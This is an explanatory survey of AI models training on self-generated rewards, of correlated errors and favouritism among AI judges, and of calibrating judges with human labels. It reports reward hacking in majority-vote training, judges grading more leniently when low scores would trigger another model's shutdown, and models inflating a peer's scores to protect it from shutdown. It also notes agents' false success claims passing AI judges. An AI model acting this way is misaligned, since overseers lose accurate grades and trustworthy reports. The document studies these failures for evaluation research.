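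Training on AI ratings improves models, but the most convincing studies used human raters for the final comparison, trained for a limited time, and relied on AI judges that had already learned from people. They don't show whether a model can keep improving on its own judgement alone. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because researchers can hide the correct answers from the model and consult them afterwards.

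### Letting the majority decide

Shafayat and colleagues ran this test with a 7-billion-parameter language model that was never given the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common final answer became the label, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1.

Voting can produce better labels than the model's individual answers. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse. The method should therefore help as long as the model is right more often than not on most of its problems.

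It worked surprisingly well at first. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model became about as good at new competition problems as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, its best result was about 75% of what training on correct answers achieved. In all three cases, its peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers continued to improve. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training ran longer. As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found strings of nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

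That is a perfect strategy under this reward. A model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself.

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, a single wrong majority can begin to reinforce itself. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but 10 of 16 attempts give 12 and the other six give 15. Under the formula that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, each wrong attempt has an advantage of about 0.77 and each right one about −1.29. Training therefore makes 12 more common, and the next vote is more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, as training proceeds, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The paper calls this reward hacking when the answer is wrong.

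Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was enough to find the right moment.
- They took all the labels from votes by the original model and never updated them. Training stayed stable and reached about the same level.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data, and did about as well as with correct answers to the full set.

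Stopping early requires a little outside correction, but the other two remedies can work without any. The original model's votes require no correct answers, and Shafayat and colleagues could identify easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed with each other. This is the best evidence that a model can manage its own training safely. But both remedies keep training stable by staying close to what the model knew at the start. Labels from a fixed model can't improve as the student does, and easy problems are by definition ones that the model can mostly solve already.

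Researchers have not settled when training on self-generated rewards works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when such rewards can replace verification. It cites findings that some reported gains came from contaminated tests or would have appeared with meaningless rewards, and that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen abilities a model already has. If these findings hold, part of the early success of majority voting isn't evidence that the model learned from its own judgement.

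### When the model also writes the questions

In Shafayat's experiment people still supplied the problems. R-Zero, a 2025 system, removes them too. Two copies of a model take different roles: a Challenger writes questions, and a Solver answers each one several times and trains on its own majority answer. If p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the majority, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

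minus a penalty for repeating itself. A question on which everyone agrees earns nothing, and one on which half the answers agree earns the maximum of 1. The questions therefore stay at the edge of the Solver's ability. *R-Zero* (2025) reports that three rounds of this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests by 6.49 points.

But the Challenger looks for the questions on which a vote is least reliable. If the Solver's answers split evenly between two numbers, the majority is little better than a coin toss. Absolute Zero, the system that sets itself programming exercises, also favours hard questions, but it can run the code to find the answer, whereas R-Zero has only the vote. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Chengsong Huang, who led the work,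 acknowledged this as a fundamental problem for such systems.

A similar system did worse over more rounds. In *AERO* (2026), labels from majority voting were only 35% accurate by the fifth round. The system's own replacement for voting held up better, but it also lost accuracy during training. *AERO* reasonably attributes the decline to harder questions, which can make a model's labels less accurate even as the model improves. But the model can't keep improving indefinitely if most of the labels it learns from are wrong.

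The decline isn't inevitable. EasyRL, the system in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), begins with a small set of labelled problems and then labels others itself. The accuracy of its labels rose over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder problems. Yu and colleagues, in their study of self-play under data scarcity, examined the effect of further rounds. Under EasyRL's settings, the larger of two models raised its score on mathematics tests from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds added little or did harm. They suspect that errors in the self-made labels had accumulated.

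*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much outside help would be enough. Its method, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the Challenger up to five human examples before it writes each question. The Solver also trains on some of these examples. The examples came from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. It includes General-Reasoner, which trained on all of WebInstruct, and SPICE, a self-play system that bases its questions on a large stock of documents.

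| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero achieves more than half of R-Few's improvement with no outside data. Adding 1% of WebInstruct, or about 2,300 examples, raises the average by roughly another 1.5 points. Adding 5%, or about 11,600 examples, raises it by 2.5 to 3 points, enough for the larger model to match the result of training on the full collection.

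The examples also kept the questions sensible. R-Zero's questions became more alike, and a measure of their word-pair variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure later recovered, but mostly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more word pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu, Liang and their co-authors again put down mainly to length. R-Few's questions became harder too, while their length and variety stayed stable.

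This is good evidence that a closed loop benefits from an outside anchor, but much weaker evidence that human raters are needed. Nobody rated anything for R-Few, which used questions and answers that people had already put on the web. SPICE did about as well using ordinary documents. R-Zero seems to lack material that its own model didn't write, which existing texts can supply.

### Open-ended tasks

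Voting can't work for a letter of complaint or a short story, since no two answers will match. In 2026, researchers tried two ways around this. Huang's next system, G-Zero, does without any judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have one model, the Proposer, write a request together with a short hint. A second model, the Generator, answers the request without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the Generator has seen the hint:

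δ = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

For example, a request might ask for a letter complaining about a late delivery, with the hint "state what you want the company to do". If the hint lowers the average log probability of the original letter's tokens from −0.50 to −0.56, δ is 0.06. The Proposer receives a higher reward for a larger δ, so it learns to find requests where a hint makes the original answer less likely. The Generator then writes a second answer using the hint and learns to prefer it to the first.

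But δ measures change, which can be for the worse. The hint "write it in rhyme" would also make the original letter much less likely. G-Zero assumes that answers with hints are better, and its mathematical guarantee weakens when they are not, because one term in the bound grows with the errors in these labels. Huang and colleagues also had to block several shortcuts by hand, penalising long hints and repeated questions and filtering out rambling answers.

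Over two rounds, the average across seven measures rose only slightly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for one model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for another. The score for general conversation, which is closest to what G-Zero was built for, rose by 3.7 points for the second model and fell by half a point for the first. Huang and colleagues conclude that their results prove models can improve using only intrinsic feedback, but a gain of about a point over two rounds doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

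J-Zero did last. It keeps a judge but trains it along with the other two models. The Challenger writes tasks on which the Solver scores badly, the Solver learns to score better, and the Judge then learns from new pairs of answers. To avoid having the Judge grade its own lessons, Chu and colleagues use pairs in which one answer ought to be better because of how it came about:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has practised answering.
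- An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's attempt to do everything at once.

J-Zero improved in every one of ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same comparison. To find out how much the Judge's training mattered, Chu and colleagues also ran a version that left the Judge as it was. These are the scores for a 4-billion-parameter model:

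| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| With an unchanging Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| With a Judge that also trains | 54.4 | 20.8 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a system can keep improving on open-ended work without new human ratings. The version with a fixed Judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect once the Solver had learned all it could from that Judge.

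The table also shows that the unchanging Judge accounts for most of the improvement, about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. That Judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. The J-Zero loop itself worked from zero data, as Chu and colleagues say, but it started with a Judge that already contained a good deal of human preference. They also used benchmark scores to decide which round's model to keep, so the system did not have to detect when it had stopped improving. No model in the experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models that people use.

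The Judge also learned from some incorrectly labelled pairs. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger AI model from outside the loop, compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, the answer assembled from subtasks was better only 21% of the time, so the Judge was mostly learning the wrong preference from those pairs. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. Training still succeeded because the other kind of pair was reliable enough early on. Nothing inside the loop would have revealed the problem, and Opus could detect it only because it didn't share the smaller models' mistakes.

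## Whether AI judges make the same mistakes

A developer who has one AI model check another, or polls a panel of models, relies on them to make different mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller models in J-Zero did. When two judges make the same mistake, they agree, so the developer sees no reason to recheck the answer.

### Accuracy, consistency and independence

A judge's accuracy is how often it is right. Its consistency is how often it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when two answers are shown in the opposite order. Two judges' errors are independent if knowing that one judge is wrong about an item doesn't help predict whether the other is. If a judge is right 95% of the time and perfectly consistent, a second copy of it will make the same errors as the first and so catch none of them.

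Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula. Suppose one judge wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each judge accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.6, both accept 6.4%.

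Checking consistency can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so the check misses its error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was typically false, after correcting for the models' habit of answering yes. Contradictions alone could have proved only 2% to 11% false.

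### What nine judges are worth

A panel of judges should average out the quirks of any one of them. How well this works depends on the correlation. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the average of n judges' errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent judges it would be σ²/n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the real panel:

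effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 9/5.8, or about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether AI judges make the same mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets of language puzzles, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of AI judges. Kohli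 then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

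On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel whose judges made independent errors. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

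Some of these "errors" are debatable, because a model that sides with 45 people out of 100 isn't clearly wrong. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. A panel also has an advantage not shown in the table, because a developer without reference labels can't identify the best single judge and may still be better off with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

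The effective number uses only the average correlation between pairs, so it can miss the worst case, in which every judge is wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half the items and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, which makes every pairwise correlation zero. All three are wrong together on a quarter of the items if the number of wrong judges is always odd, but on none if it is always even. The effective number is the same in both cases.

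Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the models predicted about 2%. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among those models could have solved them, since none of the models gave a correct answer.

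### Wrong in the same way

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the researchers looked at the questions both had got wrong. On HELM, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

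Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who half knows the subject. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail together. But those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 on simple statements whose labels were almost free of error.

The pattern persists in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

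Most of these figures come from models answering questions, not judging other models' answers. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, each marking other models' answers against its own. A judge passed a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially related ones. It also marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated stronger models. This is a serious limitation if developers want existing judges to assess systems stronger than the judges themselves.

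Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Their measure, CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

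Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right 64% of the time and would share a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 14.7/34.7, or about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

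Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Among 130 models, more capable models also made more similar errors, although the study compared only models from different developers. These models are now old. Nobody has shown whether the trend has continued at the same rate, but Chen's results give no reason to think it has reversed.

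### Do judges favour their own work?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. The result suggested that a judge might reward work because it recognises it as its own.

Later work has weakened that interpretation. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may simply find the question hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, but it would have voted for another model's inferior answers about 33% of the time. Self-preference accounts for only the 4.9-point difference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for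 an average of 89.6% of the reported effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that apparent self-preference among ten recent judges disappeared under proper controls.

On the other side, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and showing the judges who had written each answer made little difference. These results are easier to reconcile if self-recognition isn't the cause. A model that treats a drug as safe will recommend it and then approve the recommendation, which may not be favouritism but undermines the safety check just as much.

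AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Qwen's answers were the best, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed a difference in this direction, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after the researchers controlled for human verdicts on the same answers. Judges tended to favour text that they could predict more easily, which statistically accounted for much of the effect. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of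 winner in 55% of cases.

A judge can pass on its preferences to a model from another family through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave that same student only 40%, the score would be 20%. These are the average scores for GPT-4o and Gemini when the judge was related to the data generator in different ways:

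| Relationship between the judge and the generator of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges recognised their students' answers no more often than chance, but a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, which suggests that the students' styles differed. Since developers rarely disclose where their training data came from, someone choosing a judge may be unable to tell whether it is grading its own student.

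### Leniency when grades have consequences

Judges could also share a tendency to avoid giving damaging grades. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight judges the same 1,520 answers with different instructions. Some versions added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or permanent shutdown. Others said that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people, which ought to make a judge stricter.

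In every case, the judges mostly became more lenient. In the most extreme result, the share of subtly harmful answers that DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The consequences appeared nowhere in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed the change. The typical effect was much smaller and depended on the test. In the detailed results, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell by an average of about 2.7 percentage points on the HarmBench prompt set, but only about half a point on the WildGuard set.

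*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes more drastic behaviour, in which eight leading models acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), this included inflating a weak model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Such experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often this affects ordinary grading.

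Judges can be lenient without any such prompting. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that assess whether AI agents have completed tasks on a computer. It found that the main fault of judges from every model family was passing unfinished tasks. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they missed failures that ended with a claim of success. A panel of such judges would pass the same failures, and their agreement would make the verdict look more certain.

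### Why a less accurate person can be the better check

People share errors too. Raters who grew up in the same culture may all miss the same insult, and a guideline that omits a case will mislead everyone who follows it. The detailed instructions that raised agreement about hateful posts to 94% would have raised it just as much if they had been wrong. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of grading student essays, lists several problems with human graders: fatigue, drifting standards and halo effects, in which one good quality influences the rest of the grade. Tired raters may all become careless about the same long answers.

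Kohli estimated that ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the language puzzles, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is biased in people's favour because the reference label was the majority view of the same population, so a mistake most people made counted as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the hundred for each item, so the estimate leaves out the shared training and instructions of a real team.

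Even so, a human check may be worth having when people are less accurate than the AI judge. Suppose an AI judge examines 1,000 faulty answers and passes 50 of them. The developer can add a second AI judge that is just as accurate, or a person who misses 200 of the 1,000. Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the number that would get past both:

| Second check | Missed by the second check alone | Correlation with the first judge | Missed by both |
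|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 50 | 0.6 | 31 |
| Person | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Person | 200 | 0.1 | 19 |
| Person | 200 | 0.3 | 36 |

The person makes four times as many mistakes as the second AI judge but is still the better check if the correlation between the person's errors and the first judge's is below about 0.24. That correlation has to be measured, and it can't be inferred from how much people agree with each other or how much models do. Models learn from human writing and may absorb human misconceptions. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers trained on more data make more human-like mistakes.

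If there are 9,000 sound answers and the person is equally unreliable about them, the extra check will also wrongly reject about 1,800. Disagreement shows which items need another look but not which judge is right, so the developer needs some way to settle the disputes. In this calculation, an AI judge with the same error rate and equally unrelated mistakes would do as well as a person.

### What tests of the remedies found

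Choosing judges from different developers is the simplest remedy, but it helps only modestly. In Kohli's study, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading their judgements. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose slightly. Two judges that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are uncorrelated.

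Real diversity among models does help. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from similar ones when their quality was matched, although combining models rarely beat the best single model. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study in which adding judges wasn't enough by itself, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results. Developers would therefore do better to choose judges by their measured errors than by their brand, and measuring those errors again requires some reference labels.

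A second approach is to give the judges different evidence. Gorbett and colleagues tried reading a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the reading from each model was more accurate. The errors were at least as correlated as before. The *OSReward* result suggests a more promising version, in which one judge reads the agent's account and another sees only the state of the computer, but that study didn't test this arrangement.

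AI judges should not see each other's verdicts, whatever evidence they are given. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a note asserting a verdict swayed AI judges substantially, even when it came from an earlier AI judge. Notes from a supposed domain expert swayed them most. So judges who work in sequence and read one another's comments may agree only because the first one was confident.

Written reference answers most directly address the problem that Kim and colleagues identified. A judge that compares an answer with a correct one need not rely on its own mistaken belief, and it can recognise a right answer that it would not have found. There is little direct evidence on this. Baumartz and colleagues' review mentions one test of short-answer grading, in which a model given a reference answer performed comparably to one without it. Reference answers are also hard to write for tasks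 with many good solutions. Even where they work, every judge on the panel depends on the same text, so any mistake in it affects them all.

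## Calibration and the human labels it needs

A common argument for keeping human raters is that AI systems need them for calibration. The word has two meanings, and the argument is much stronger for one than the other. Calibration of confidence is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 700 of them should be correct. Calibration of a judge means measuring the judge's errors against reference labels and correcting for them. A judge may need this even if it gives no confidence estimates.

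### How sure a model is

Pretraining alone can produce well-calibrated confidence. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the four options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities matched closely, but they matched much less well after the later stages of training, which included RLHF, even though the two versions did equally well on exams on average.

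GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other models and offers an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. Statisticians call this penalty proper because, on average, it is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Training on demonstrations uses the same penalty, but direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model using comparisons between answers, does not. In three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the version that had also learned from comparisons was poorly calibrated, and worse than both the pretrained version and the one trained further only on demonstrations. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after direct preference optimization, and proposes further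 fine-tuning to repair it. On this evidence, training on preferences is more likely to worsen a model's calibration than to improve it.

Training with a checker can do damage too. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had a model state its confidence, q, after each answer and changed the reward to

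reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, but with 10% confidence it loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Not every proper penalty favours the answer most likely to be right. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model would earn 0 for an answer it knew was wrong and gave no chance of being right, but about −0.19 on average for an answer with an even chance, so it could learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

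Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

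| | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error on the trained task | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The pretrained model had to write its confidence as a number, whereas OpenAI read GPT-4's probabilities directly. A model can be well calibrated by one method and badly by the other, so the pretrained model's error of 0.53 need not contradict OpenAI's result. The ordinary reward lowered the error on the trained task, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high, but raised it on other tasks.

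A program compared the model's answers with stored ones and no one rated them, so factual outcomes can calibrate confidence without a rater. The same method should work for weather forecasts or for predictions of whether code will pass its tests. It is less reliable outside the training task, where stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). A developer who wants reliable confidence about medical questions will probably need medical outcomes.

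Outcomes can't replace human labels when the outcome is a human judgement. If a model is 80% sure that readers will find a short story moving, only readers can show whether it was right. Good calibration may also be of little use. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust.

### Correcting a judge's average

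Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 100,000 outputs is acceptable. An AI judge can score all of them, but it makes mistakes. People can score only a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two:

corrected rate = average AI score on all the outputs + average of (human score − AI score) on the labelled sample

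Here is an invented example. The judge passes 80% of the 100,000 outputs. People then label 400 outputs drawn at random, with these results:

| | Human pass | Human fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI pass | 304 | 16 |
| AI fail | 4 | 76 |

The judge wrongly passed 16 outputs, or 4%, and wrongly failed four, or 1%. The human scores are therefore 3 percentage points lower on average than the AI scores, and the corrected rate is 77%.

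The uncertainty has two sources, the size of the labelled sample and the number of AI scores:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the AI scores / 100,000)

The variance of the differences is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and the variance of the AI scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Without the judge, the relevant variance would be that of the human scores, 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. The differences vary much less than the human scores because the judge and the people agree on 95% of outputs, where the difference is zero.

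| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI scores alone | 80% | 0.13 |
| 400 human labels alone | 77% | 2.1 |
| Both combined | 77% | 1.1 |

Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 1,400 human labels. The judge alone looks far more precise than either of the other methods, but its estimate is 3 points off. Ten million AI scores would cut its standard error to about 0.013 points without reducing that error, and no one could detect the error from those scores alone.

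The basic method requires the labelled outputs to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If the developer labels only short answers because they are quicker to read, the correction may be wrong for long ones. The developer also can't use the same 400 labels both to improve the judge's instructions and to measure its errors. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the labels, because human mistakes carry through into the judge's measured error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

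A small sample can make a judge look more accurate than it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that perfect agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". A judge that is wrong about 10% of outputs would still match all 30 labels about 4% of the time.

Developers can get more from a fixed number of human labels by choosing carefully which outputs to label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output on which AI and human ratings are harder to predict from each other. Suppose long and short answers are equally common, but the differences between human and AI scores have four times the standard deviation on long answers. The best split of 400 labels would be 320 for long answers and 80 for short ones. The developer would still give the two groups equal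 weight in the overall estimate.

Reference labels don't have to come from people. A biopsy, for example, can correct an AI judge that reads scans. But developers mostly use AI judges on tasks that have no checker, and often only people can supply trusted labels for those tasks. The case for human raters is therefore stronger for calibrating judges than for calibrating confidence.

### Why judges save less on the newest models

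In the example, the judge made each human label as useful as about three and a half labels without it, because the judge was right on about 95% of outputs while the model it judged succeeded on only 77%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by much less when it is no more accurate than the model.

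Let b be the share of outputs that the reference labels pass, and a the share on which the judge agrees with those labels. If a is at least 50% and no greater than b, then

label multiplier ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 2

The label multiplier is the number of reference labels that would give the same precision without the AI judge, divided by the number used with it. Here ρ is the correlation between the AI scores and the reference labels, not between two judges' errors. Under the theorem's conditions, ρ² is at most one half, so the developer saves at most half the labels, however many AI scores are available.

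The theorem also assumes that scores are pass-or-fail, that the labelled outputs are drawn at random, and that the method gives the right answer on average and does not model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that report probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.

To see why this matters most for the newest models, suppose the judge in the example keeps making the same mistakes, wrongly passing 4% of all outputs and wrongly failing 1%, while the models it judges get better:

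| Model's true pass rate | Largest possible label multiplier | What 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3.7 | about 1,490 |
| 90% | 1.9 | about 770 |
| 95% | 1.1 | about 440 |

At 95%, the judge's errors are as common as the model's failures, so measuring one takes about as many labels as measuring the other. The simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the differences between the human and AI scores vary more than the human scores do. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which multiplies the AI scores by an adjustable weight. With a well-chosen weight, using the judge can't make the estimate less precise. The multipliers in the table assume the best weight.

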